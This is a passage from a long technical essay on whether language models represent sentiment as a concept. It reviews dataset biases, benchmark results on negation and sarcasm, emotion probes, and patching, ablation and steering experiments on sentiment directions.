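1. The meaning of a text depends on how its words combine, and negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse what any word contributes.
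2. A competent speaker therefore doesn't judge a review by the presence of "amazing" alone.
3. If "amazing" occurs mostly in favourable reviews, a model can score well without knowing how words combine.
4. A test of understanding should therefore contain no such correlation. Among the texts with "amazing", half should be favourable.

They model how the correlation gets into a dataset by imagining a writer who starts from balanced texts but discards unfavourable ones containing "amazing" with probability $r$. For every favourable text with the word, $1-r$ unfavourable ones survive, so

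$$P(\text{favourable}\mid\text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{1+(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

With $r = 0.8$, this is 0.83. Collecting more texts in the same way doesn't change that value, but it makes small biases easier to detect. A word that occurs 100 times needs a share of 65% to be three standard errors from one half, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 51.5%.

Gardner and colleagues applied this kind of test to edited IMDB reviews from the contrast sets, where every edit had reversed the label, and found about as many single-word correlations as in the originals. An editor who replaces "bad" with "great" to make a review favourable leaves "great" as reliable a sign of praise as before. Gardner and colleagues also prove, under strong independence assumptions, that edits to a biased dataset remove these correlations only if they reverse the label about half the time (or if they change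 every word, which isn't practical).

The obvious objection is that "excellent" really is evidence of a favourable opinion. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) contrasts this kind of correlation with another, using an example in which both "pizza" and "amazing" go with favourable reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza but would be unlikely to use "amazing" as a complaint, so only the correlation with "pizza" is likely to disappear in new reviews.

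Eisenstein also uses a toy grammar to show when a word like "amazing" would carry no information about sentiment. In this grammar, a favourable sentence either asserts something good ("is great") or denies something bad ("isn't disappointing"), and an unfavourable sentence either asserts something bad or denies something good. If 90% of sentences of both kinds are assertions, "great" occurs in 90% of the favourable sentences and 10% of the unfavourable ones (ignoring synonyms). For neither the adjective nor the negation to indicate sentiment on its own, half of favourable sentences would have to deny something bad, and people don't write reviews that way.

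*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes the difference in terms of necessity and sufficiency. A feature is necessary to the extent that changing it would change the label, and sufficient to the extent that adding it would produce the label. A director's name is neither necessary nor sufficient. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so even an ideal reader has to use it together with the words around it.

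Balancing single words also doesn't remove every shortcut. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a toy training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs equally often with each label, but a model can memorise the four pairs and then mislabel "not very good". The kettle sentences above have the same flaw, since "sturdy and" occurs only in praise and "sturdy or" only in a complaint. Balancing all combinations of words would leave nothing to learn from. Schwartz and Stanovsky also think balancing would remove something valuable, because a reader with little context should fall back on a word's usual implications.

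The objection shows that using "excellent" isn't a mistake. A network that predicts text would lose information if it ignored the word, as the log-odds account of the writer's attitude shows. Gardner and colleagues accept that using the correlation is sensible if the goal is just to classify reviews accurately. Their argument is about tests, and it survives the objection. If "excellent" reliably goes with praise in the test texts, a good score can't show that the model does more than detect that word. To have a concept of sentiment, a model needs a clear verdict effect, but its wording effect doesn't have to be zero.

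Changing the verdict while keeping a particular word means changing something else, and Joshi and colleagues warn that the model may fail because of the new material. They tested RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on pairs of sentences that share most of their words although the first does not imply the second. It was right on 93.6% of such pairs from an ordinary dataset but on only 56.2% from one built with rarer constructions. A model that fails on the phone sentences may also have trouble with comparisons rather than with sentiment, which is a reason to reverse the verdict in several ways.

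### Negation, sarcasm and opinions without opinion words

Fairly recent models still have trouble with negation, at least open ones without instruction training. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compared the scores that base models gave to right and wrong answers after affirmative and negated prompts, none of which asked about opinions.

| Model | Affirmative prompts | Negated prompts |
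|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 91.7% | 64.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 88.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.6% | 55.7% |
| Mistral 0.1 | 95.8% | 52.8% |

The same models scored above 97% on a measure of sensitivity to negation. The "not" apparently affected them almost every time, but often too weakly to reverse the answer. In the two-by-two design, this would appear as a verdict effect alongside a large wording effect.

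The form of the negation matters too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found very different accuracy for the same negation written as a prefix, as in "unlikely", and with the word "not". A model that relied only on meaning would be equally accurate on both. The paper also cites earlier work in which instruction training reduced the problem, so the assistants people use probably have less difficulty than the base-model figures suggest.

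Models now differ enormously in how well they recognise sarcasm. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, had 59 models sort 1,000 invented social media posts about research into five categories, including praise, critique and sarcasm. The best low-cost models agreed with the reference labels 97% to 99% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, agreed on only 4% of the hard sarcastic posts. Sarcastic praise expresses an unfavourable verdict in pleasant words, so a model that relies on wording would be expected to fail in this way.

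The high scores warrant some caution because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and a post received a label only if those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed on it. This procedure leaves out sarcasm that strong models disagree about and may leave out sarcasm that all three miss. Haman checked the final labels personally, but also cites research in which people agreed poorly about what was sarcastic.

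The evidence on mixed reviews is weaker. *An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave significantly different answers when asked repeatedly for the sentiment of a single review. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026), a survey, reports that language models lag behind specialised systems on complex structured tasks, which require more than a single overall label. Neither result measures whether a model weighs praise against criticism as a reader would, and both come from models that are no longer the strongest.

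People can also express sentiment without opinion words, as in "The battery lasted twenty minutes." *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) describes implicit sentiment as sentiment conveyed through factual descriptions. According to *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (2026), early language models were generally poor at recognizing it without training in the relevant domain, while newer ones look promising. Such texts seem well suited to separating sentiment from wording because they contain no "excellent" or "awful" to count, though other words in them may still indicate the sentiment.

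### Emotional scenes without emotion words

The most careful attempt so far to remove the telltale words concerns emotion rather than sentiment. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 480 short texts for studying what happens inside language models. Of these, 192 are vignettes that each convey one of eight emotions, including rage, grief and ecstasy, through the situation alone, without naming the emotion or using a close synonym. Each vignette has a neutral version with the same characters and setting and about the same length. In one vignette, a man finds that his brother has secretly emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, he looks through similar papers, but the balance has grown and his brother only co-signed the account.

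Another 48 vignettes are milder. The remaining 48 texts vividly describe things like a lathe cutting brass, to test whether a probe is responding to rich detail.

Keeman reports the main probing results in an earlier paper, *Whether, Not Which* (2026), which used a smaller set of 96 vignettes and 96 neutral versions. It tested base and instruction-trained versions of three models. Linear probes had to separate emotional from neutral texts, and other probes had to tell the eight emotions apart. For comparison, a set of 80 texts named their emotions outright ("I was devastated"). All scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

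| Model | Layer where emotional vs neutral reaches 1.000 | Eight emotions, named | Eight emotions, unnamed | Trained on named, tested on unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 6 of 16 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruct | 4 of 16 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 4 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 3 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 |
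| Gemma 2 9B, base | 5 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 4 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 |

Keeman concludes from the perfect scores that the models detect emotional significance from the situation itself, which refutes the idea that they merely spot keywords. A further check used 24 neutral texts as vivid and detailed as the vignettes. The probe gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the vignettes, so it wasn't simply responding to vivid writing.

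The results rule out emotion *names* as the explanation, but not other words. The man's vignette has an empty account and withdrawals, whereas its neutral version has growth and deposits. In Keeman's own checks on the larger set, such differences are enough for VADER, a sentiment scorer based on a word list, to give the vignettes significantly lower scores than the neutral texts. The published test statistic implies that VADER scores the vignette lower in about 69% of all possible pairings of a vignette with a neutral text. A neural emotion classifier that takes context into account separates them in about 73% of pairings, which is hardly better. Keeman points out correctly that the words behind VADER's result, such as "death" and "wrong", describe situations and don't name emotions, but a probe can use "death" as a cue just as easily as "grief".

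VADER's word list is also fixed in advance, whereas a probe learns from the texts which words matter. The fair comparison would be a classifier trained on the same vignettes using only word counts or averaged static vectors, and neither paper reports one. Such a classifier would probably do well, because Barenholtz used static vectors to recover emotions from stories that never named them. A single author also wrote all the vignettes and their neutral versions, and may have made scenes neutral in habitual ways that a probe could learn.

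A perfect score in an early layer doesn't by itself show whether the network is using an abstract representation or word cues. Understanding that a brother's signature on a form means betrayal requires combining information from several sentences. A network can start on this within three or four layers, but those are also the layers where individual words are easiest to read. We would expect a perfect score there if the texts contained many small, easily detected word cues. The score is also compatible with Keeman's interpretation, which is that these layers carry an early, crude signal that something important has happened.

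The last column of the table is better evidence of abstraction than the perfect scores. A probe trained on texts such as "I was devastated" can't have learned to rely on mentions of empty bank accounts, but it still distinguished the unnamed emotions with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.94. The models must therefore represent something common to both ways of conveying an emotion. But static vectors place "devastated" near words for events that devastate people, so this comparison needs the same word-based baseline.

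A more basic problem for sentiment is that the perfect scores come from separating emotional texts from neutral ones, and the emotional texts include both grief and ecstasy. A state that responded equally to a funeral and a wedding would pass, even though it couldn't distinguish praise from blame. The eight-emotion probes are more relevant, but their scoring penalizes confusing rage with grief, which are both negative, as much as confusing grief with ecstasy.

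A two-by-two version of the vignettes would be a much harder test. Suppose the man is looking at his daughter's student loan instead of her college fund. The balance is still zero and his brother's signature is still on six secret transactions, but now his brother has paid off the debt. Most of the words that could reveal the sentiment are the same, but the event is a gift instead of a betrayal. Changing a single number, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with the dose of a medicine, gives a probe even fewer differences in wording to use.

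## Whether the model uses what it represents

Rewriting texts can show what affects the activation along a direction inside a language model, but not whether the rest of the model uses that direction. To test this, researchers keep the text the same and change the activation along the direction while the model is running.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Patching along a direction gives one text the projection of another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write the patch from text A into text B as

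$$a_B' = a_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

Here $a_B$ is the activation on B, $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the projections of the two texts' activations onto $v$. Ablation replaces the projection $p$ with $m$, which is either the average projection over many texts or zero, so $a' = a + (m - p)\,v$. Steering adds the same amount $\alpha$ regardless of the projection, so $a' = a + \alpha v$.

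Take a network with two units, the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and an average projection of 0:

| | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable text A | (3, 4) | 5 |
| Unfavourable text B | (1, −7) | −5 |
| B, patched from A | (7, 1) | 5 |
| B, ablated | (4, −3) | 0 |
| B, steered by 20 | (13, 9) | 15 |

The patch has to raise the projection by 10, so it adds 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) to B's activation. None of the three interventions changes the part of B's activation perpendicular to $v$.

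Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary. If the model judges sentiment less accurately without it, the model seems to have depended on it. If accuracy doesn't change, the direction may still matter, because another part of the network can hold a copy of the information or make up for the loss.

Patching tests whether the direction is sufficient. If B's output looks like A's after the patch, changing one number was enough to produce the difference, given the rest of B's activation. Steering is a less strict test of sufficiency because the steered projection of 15 is three times as large as either text produces, whereas a patch only uses values that occur in real texts. Even so, the patched *combination* (7, 1) might not occur in any real text.

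Any large enough change can disrupt a network, so these experiments need controls. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies directions that separate one human language from another, compares each steering step with a step of the same size in a random direction. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* compares its ablations with ablations of 50 random subspaces per model.

Researchers can also patch a whole layer to locate the relevant information. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) did this for the valence of good and bad news, but points out that a layer can matter because it passes information along, even if it doesn't store valence as a direction. The paper therefore took a good-news direction from the most important layer and used it to steer 50 neutral prompts in three small models. Adding it moved 92% to 100% of the prompts towards positive valence, and subtracting it moved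 70% to 84% towards negative.

### A sentiment direction from toy reviews

Tigges and colleagues applied all three methods to sentiment. They worked mainly with GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of openly available models, with 85 million to 2.8 billion weights. These models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to every token's activation. The researchers looked for a direction in this running total, which is called the residual stream.

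The researchers' toy reviews all follow one template. One example is "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", followed by "Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb are either both positive or both negative, so a competent model should continue with a word like "great" after a positive review and "terrible" after a negative one. The researchers used 85 adjectives and eight verbs, and held back 30 of the adjectives for testing.

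Three methods each found a direction in the activations at the adjective. Clustering (k-means) sorts the activations into two groups by closeness, without labels, and the direction runs from one group's centre to the other's. Logistic regression uses the labels, and its weights give the direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) patches between favourable and unfavourable reviews along a trial direction, and adjusts that direction by gradient descent until the patch changes the predicted words as much as possible.

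The clustering used no labels, but the researchers had chosen inputs that differed mainly in valence, by placing only strongly positive and strongly negative adjectives in a fixed sentence.

In the first layer of Pythia-2.8B, the cosines between the three directions ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, compared with less than 0.02 for a random direction. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all three are noisy approximations of the same direction. The agreement is far beyond chance, but a cosine of 0.824, the figure for DAS and clustering, leaves about a third of the DAS direction's squared length (1 − 0.824² ≈ 0.32) perpendicular to the clustering direction.

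### Negation across the layers

Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 short examples with negated words, like "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you." For each one, they compared the projection at the negated word in layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2 small. Its sign changed in 26 of the 27 examples with the directions from clustering and DAS, and in all 27 with the direction from logistic regression. "Fail" and "doubt" changed from negative to positive, and "like" changed from positive to negative.

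Neither a general drift from layer to layer nor a tally that gives each word a fixed score can explain changes in both directions. By layer 10, the state at "fail" depends on "never". But the network could do this with a fairly simple rule, such as reversing the value of whatever follows a negating word, and 27 hand-written examples can't rule that out. The experiment also only measures projections, so it doesn't show whether any later part of the network uses the reversed value.

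### Patching and the choice of direction

To test whether Pythia-1.4B uses each direction, the researchers patched its activations along that direction and measured the logit difference, the log-odds of the favourable answer against the unfavourable one. On their scale, 50% means the patch brought the difference to zero, and 100% means it reversed the difference completely.

They then tried the same directions on SST. They kept the phrases that the model already classified correctly, which excluded 17%, and matched the rest into 460 pairs of equal length. After each phrase the model had to choose between "Positive" and "Negative". The results are for the best layer in each case:

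| Direction from | Toy reviews: change | Toy reviews: flipped | SST: change | SST: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Clustering | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| Random choice | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

A direction fitted to change the model's answers on one template about films also reversed more than half of its sentiment classifications of phrases from real reviews. This is impressive, and Tigges and colleagues call it "a remarkable generalization result". It holds only for the direction fitted this way; the direction found by clustering reversed about one classification in seven.

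The search for an effective direction seems to have adapted partly to the template. When DAS could use more than one dimension, its effect on the toy reviews stayed at about 110%, but its effect on SST fell from 47.0% with one dimension to 42.8% with two and 35.9% with three. The 53.5% may therefore overstate how much the model relies on sentiment. The 14.8% is probably too low, since clustering gives only a rough direction, but clustering didn't choose that direction for its effect on the model's verdicts. The direction still flipped about 25 times as many verdicts as a random one.

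An earlier version of the study, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), reports two further directions that weren't fitted to the output. They flipped 12.3% and 17.4% of the SST verdicts, so the gap between DAS and the other methods isn't specific to clustering. In that version, the toy directions also usually worked best on SST in the middle layers. If they merely reflected the static vectors of words like "incredible", they would be more likely to work best in the first layer.

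Interventions aren't always most effective at the layers where a property is easiest to read. *Steering Without Breaking* steered the sentiment of a small diffusion language model in four groups of three layers. Steering layers 5 to 7 changed the share of positive texts by 74.2 percentage points from one steering extreme to the other, compared with 59.8 for layers 9 to 11, even though probes were most accurate in layers 8 to 11. A change made early passes through more of the network, which can amplify it. Probe accuracy at a layer therefore doesn't measure how much the model uses the property there.

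### What ablation removed

The ablation experiments used the larger Pythia-2.8B. Tigges and colleagues again chose SST phrases that the model classified correctly, but only those with at least one comma. They replaced the projection onto the DAS direction with its average, at every token and in every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. When they ablated the direction only at the commas, accuracy fell to 82%.

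Guessing gives 50%, so the model had 50 points of above-chance accuracy to lose. The two ablations removed

$$\frac{100-62}{100-50} = 76\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{100-82}{100-50} = 36\%$$

of it. On 2,000 longer IMDB reviews, also preselected, accuracy fell from 100% to 57%, which is 86% of the above-chance accuracy. Ablating random directions changed the SST results by less than 1%.

The preselection can inflate the drop in accuracy without changing the share of above-chance accuracy that is lost. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 phrases right, and ablation reverses 38% of its answers, whether right or wrong. It then gets 80 × 0.62 + 20 × 0.38 = 57.2 right. The drop is 22.8 points instead of 38, but that is still 76% of the 30 points above chance. The greater problem is that the selection tends to leave out sarcasm, faint praise and mixed verdicts, because a small model is most likely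 to get them wrong. These texts also best separate sentiment from wording.

The random directions are also a weak control. Activations vary very little along most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so setting the projection to its average removes almost nothing. A better control would be a direction along which activations vary as much as they do along the sentiment direction, but for some other reason, such as the texts' length or genre. If ablating that direction didn't change the verdicts, we could be more confident that the damage from ablating the sentiment direction was specific to sentiment.

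The researchers repeated their main findings in Gemma, Qwen and StableLM models, so the results aren't specific to Pythia. But the 76% may not carry over to larger models. A model with 2.8 billion weights is tiny by 2026 standards, and larger ones have more room for spare copies and compensating parts.

### Sentiment stored at punctuation

A comma, like the full stop at the end of an SST sentence, can hold sentiment only if the network has carried it there from earlier words.

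Tigges and colleagues wrote short stories in which, for example, Jack loves parties and Carl hates them. Both receive an invitation, and the model has to predict whether Jack feels "excited" or "nervous". A transformer uses attention to move information between tokens. It assigns a weight to each earlier token, then adds up the tokens' value vectors in those proportions. The researchers kept the attention weights fixed and replaced only the value vectors with those from a version of the story with the opposite preferences.

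Patching the phrases before the punctuation reduced the logit difference by 38%, patching only the commas and full stops by 37%, and patching everything by 75%. About half of the effect came through the punctuation. Its share grew when the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences about hats and bicycles after each character's preference. Patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases when no text was inserted, and 1.15 times when 22 tokens were added.

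In SST, replacing the entire activation at every comma with the average comma activation lowered accuracy by 19 points, only one point more than removing the sentiment direction there. For this task, nearly everything useful at the commas seems to lie along that one direction. This is good evidence that the model builds a summary of sentiment and uses it later, although the summary of a clause could still be a tally of its words.

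### A patch can open a pathway the model doesn't use

The ablations all used the direction from DAS, and Makelov and colleagues show how such a direction can mislead. They use a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x$$

Only the third unit carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is called disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is called dormant.

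Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1/\sqrt2, 1/\sqrt2, 0)$, changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly the output for $x = 5$. This happens because the variation in the first unit has switched on the second, which the network never uses on its own, but the result makes it look as if the direction carried the input through the network.

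Ablation doesn't detect this. Suppose the average input is 0 and we ablate the same direction when $x = 5$. The units go from (5, 0, 5) to (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output is −5 + 5 = 0. The direction therefore looks necessary as well as sufficient, even though the network doesn't use it.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". They ran DAS inside a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that expands the activation from 768 numbers to 3,072 and then compresses it again. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in the expanded space are disconnected because the compression discards them. Patching the direction from DAS moved the model 46.7% of the way to a tie between the two names. Without its disconnected part, the direction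 moved the model only 13.5% of the way, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer.

A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. It moved the model 140.7% of the way to a tie, or 127.5% without the part that the relevant later components can't read. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, which all information at a token has to pass through. Tigges and colleagues looked there, which makes the worst version of the problem less likely for sentiment. They also acknowledge the danger and offer logistic regression as a check. By that check, the effect is real but much smaller on SST, as the patching table shows.

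Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the test of removing the disconnected part to the third unit of the toy network, which does carry the signal. Patching that unit from 5 into 1 gives 5, as it should. But part of the unit's direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching along the rest, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives only 1.8, so the correct unit would fail the test too. Wu and colleagues add that the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

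Their first point is a good one, and it means that nobody should use the removal test alone. It doesn't explain why patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect when patching the whole MLP had none. Makelov and colleagues admit that two parts of the MLP could normally cancel each other out, but they think it unlikely that this happens in layer after layer. (Neel Nanda is an author of both the sentiment study and the paper on the illusion, and Atticus Geiger is an author of both the sentiment study and the reply.)

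### How often it happens

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common interventions often produce activations unlike any the network produces in normal use. Some of these activations are harmless, but others trigger hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to tell the two apart by planting hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions had relied on them.

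When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes got more than half of their effect from the planted pathway, for most kinds of pathway. When the task was to choose between "is" and "are", where the model's own signal is strong, the figure was at most 7% for GPT-2 but reached 76% in the largest model. A search for an effective direction seems to find whichever one is easiest to find.

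The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. Liu and Chen kept the later units within the range of values they have when the model gives the same answer without intervention, then measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. At most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions, including DAS, depended heavily on units outside their normal range. The same check detected 80% to 94% of the successes that used the more visible kinds of planted pathways. But it detected no more than 2.6% when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, so it would have missed most natural pathways of that kind.

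Neither task involved sentiment. Liu and Chen's remedy, which could be tried on sentiment, is to penalise DAS for pushing later activations away from their normal patterns. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on the more visible pathways from nearly all to under 5%, and DAS still succeeded in 87% to 89% of cases. If a sentiment direction fitted with this penalty still flipped about half of the SST verdicts, the case for the original figure would be much stronger.

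To show that a model represents sentiment and uses it, researchers need to find a direction that the model itself relies on. A company that only wants to make a chatbot's reviews more cheerful can use any direction that has that effect, even if the model doesn't otherwise rely on it.

### Sentiment, or only the word "great"?

A direction could pass every test so far by making pleasant words more likely. DAS searched for a direction that raised the probability of words like "great" relative to words like "terrible". Such a direction always exists at the end of the network, because moving the activation there along the difference between the output vectors for "great" and "terrible" favours "great", whatever the text is about.

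The evidence goes somewhat beyond this. The direction transfers to the answers "Positive" and "Negative", works best in the middle layers, and matters at commas far from the answer. But "Positive", "excited" and "great" are all pleasant words, so these results still concern only the tone of the model's output. The steering experiment by Tigges and colleagues has the same limitation, as did the 2017 experiments with the sentiment unit. Tigges and colleagues added multiples of the direction to GPT-2 small while it continued a glowing film review, and the continuations became steadily more negative. They used a single prompt.

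A better test would use conclusions that follow from a verdict but don't consist of praise or blame. Suppose a model reads an unfavourable restaurant review, and researchers patch in the sentiment projection from a favourable one. They do this at every token of the review but at none of the question that follows, so that the patch can't act directly on the answer:

| Text after the review | If the direction carries the verdict | If it only promotes pleasant words |
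|---|---|---|
| "After this review, getting a table there will be" | "hard" becomes likelier | "easy" becomes likelier |
| "Fans of the place sit in row A and critics in row B. The reviewer sits in row" | "A" becomes likelier | No consistent change |
| The same, with the rows exchanged | "B" becomes likelier | No consistent change |
| "The restaurant is in the city of" | No change | No change |

The two explanations predict different answers to the first prompt, because a good review makes a table harder to get. Swapping the rows guards against a direction that merely favours the letter A. The last prompt tests whether the patch has disturbed unrelated information.

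The model would first have to answer such questions correctly without any patch, which rules out GPT-2 small and probably most of the models that Tigges and colleagues used. A positive result would show that the model uses what it represents, and would also go some way towards meeting the philosophers' requirement that someone with a concept draws the right conclusions from it. A list of pleasant words can't meet that requirement.

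### Setting sentiment to a chosen degree

Patching between a rave and a complaint tests only two values, but sentiment comes in degrees. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, developed a way to set a graded property to any chosen value. They fit a regression that predicts the property from the activation, then make the smallest change that gives the desired prediction. If the regression's weights are $\beta$, the current prediction is $\hat y$ and the target is $y^*$, the change is

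$$\Delta = \frac{y^* - \hat y}{\lVert\beta\rVert^2}\,\beta$$

If the weights are (0.3, 0.4), their squared length is 0.25, so adding (0.3, 0.4) to the activation raises the predicted rating by 0.25, from 0.60 to 0.85.

Zhou and colleagues studied verb bias, the degree to which a verb favours "gave a book to her" over "gave her a book". They extracted vectors from Llama models processing example sentences and added these vectors to the activation on new sentences. Normally, a vector from a verb that favours "to her" pushes the model further towards that form. When they replaced each verb's bias $b$ with $1 - b$, the relationship reversed. When they gave all 22 verbs the same extreme bias, the differences between verbs largely disappeared. A direction that merely disrupted the network might change the output, but it would be unlikely to produce these specific results.

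SST's slider ratings would allow the same experiment with sentiment. It could also help to separate how favourable a text is from how certain it is that the text is favourable. For example, readers rated "Light, cute and forgettable" 0.6, and an experimenter could set its value along the sentiment direction to 0.93. If the direction measures degree, the model should shift from words like "pleasant" to words like "superb". If it measures certainty, the model should assign a higher probability to the review being favourable without predicting stronger praise.

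Zhou and colleagues also found a case where a successful edit didn't reveal normal use. People and language models are more likely to repeat a sentence form if it was unexpected for the verb. The extracted vectors contained information about how unexpected the form had been, and editing that information changed the model's preferences in the predicted, graded way. But adding the unedited vectors didn't make the model repeat unexpected forms more strongly. The same could be true of a sentiment direction, which is one more reason to combine edits with ablation and with tests on unaltered activations.

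### The same direction later in a conversation

All the sentiment experiments above used short, self-contained texts, so their results might not hold in longer conversations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, then followed it through longer conversations. In one, the model plays a character that talks about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end, false answers about chakras projected further towards the "true" end than true ones did, while answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they had been. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-weight model and hardly present in the 4-billion-weight one, so small models may be a poor guide to how larger ones behave in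 long conversations.

The effects of steering can also reverse. For this experiment, the researchers used a different direction, fitted at the token just before the answer, which predicted whether the model would say "Yes". With no earlier conversation, steering along this direction made "Yes" more likely, as intended. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made "Yes" *less* likely on questions about chakras. It still worked roughly as intended after a conversation about whether the model was conscious, so steering that works after one long conversation may fail after another.

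Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction for ethical and unethical answers reversed after they told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer. This was the closest they came to testing sentiment.

For sentiment, a reversal like that could be a good sign. If two friends have agreed to say the opposite of what they mean, "This kettle is wonderful" is a complaint. A direction that tracks the verdict should then give it a negative projection, while one that tracks wording should stay positive. Researchers would need to patch the direction as well as read it to tell whether the verdict or the direction's meaning has changed. If a patch towards "favourable" makes the model predict that the speaker will keep the kettle both before and after the agreement, the direction has kept its meaning. If the patch makes the model predict a return after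 the agreement, the direction has the same fault as the "Yes" direction after the chakra conversation.

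## Whether it is one concept, and which one

Even if the model uses a direction that follows the verdict when the wording changes, that direction could represent something other than sentiment. It might track valence in general, including the pleasantness of events nobody has given an opinion on. It might be a blend of separate states for joy, anger, disgust and so on, or work for only one style of writing. When a text mentions several people, it is also unclear whose feeling the direction follows. Most of the evidence on these questions dates from 2026 and comes from research on emotions.

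### From 171 emotions to one axis

Sofroniew and colleagues began with a list of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories for every combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics, which makes 205,200 stories. They then ran the model over the stories and averaged its activation over the tokens of each one, starting at the 50th, when the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion $e$ is

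$$v_e = \bar a_e - \bar a$$

where $\bar a_e$ is the average activation for stories about $e$ and $\bar a$ is the average over all the emotions. As in Barenholtz's later test with static vectors, they also removed the main ways in which neutral dialogues vary. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Principal component analysis showed how the 171 vectors are arranged. This method finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the perpendicular direction along which they differ most, and so on. The first component ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier psychological study, positions along this component correlated with rated pleasantness at r = 0.81. The second component correlated at r = 0.66 with arousal, which is how activated or calm an emotion is.

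Valence, the dimension that dominated Osgood's studies of word meaning, is therefore also the one along which these emotion vectors differ most, but it accounts for only about 26% of the variation. Terror, rage and shame are all unpleasant, and their vectors differ along other directions. A single scale from good to bad could not separate them in this way, so a sentiment direction is at most one of several axes.

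The arrangement itself is weak evidence that the model has more than word associations. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by it and expected simple word embeddings to give something similar. Hollowell confirmed this when repeating the procedure on Gemma 2 27B with new stories of the same design. The static embeddings accounted for 23% of the variation in people's ratings of pleasantness, and the later layer for 52% (the squares of the correlations, 0.48 and 0.72). "Afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.96 before any layer had processed the text.

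Hollowell used a base model, so the valence axis doesn't depend on the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. We would expect this if training a model only to predict text tends to produce the axis.

Arousal is less stable. Its correlation with the second component was 0.18 in the static embeddings and 0.67 at the later layer. The second figure is almost the same as in Claude, but Hollowell does not count this as a successful replication. The component matched arousal consistently only in the later layers, and only with the full list of emotions. With random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43.

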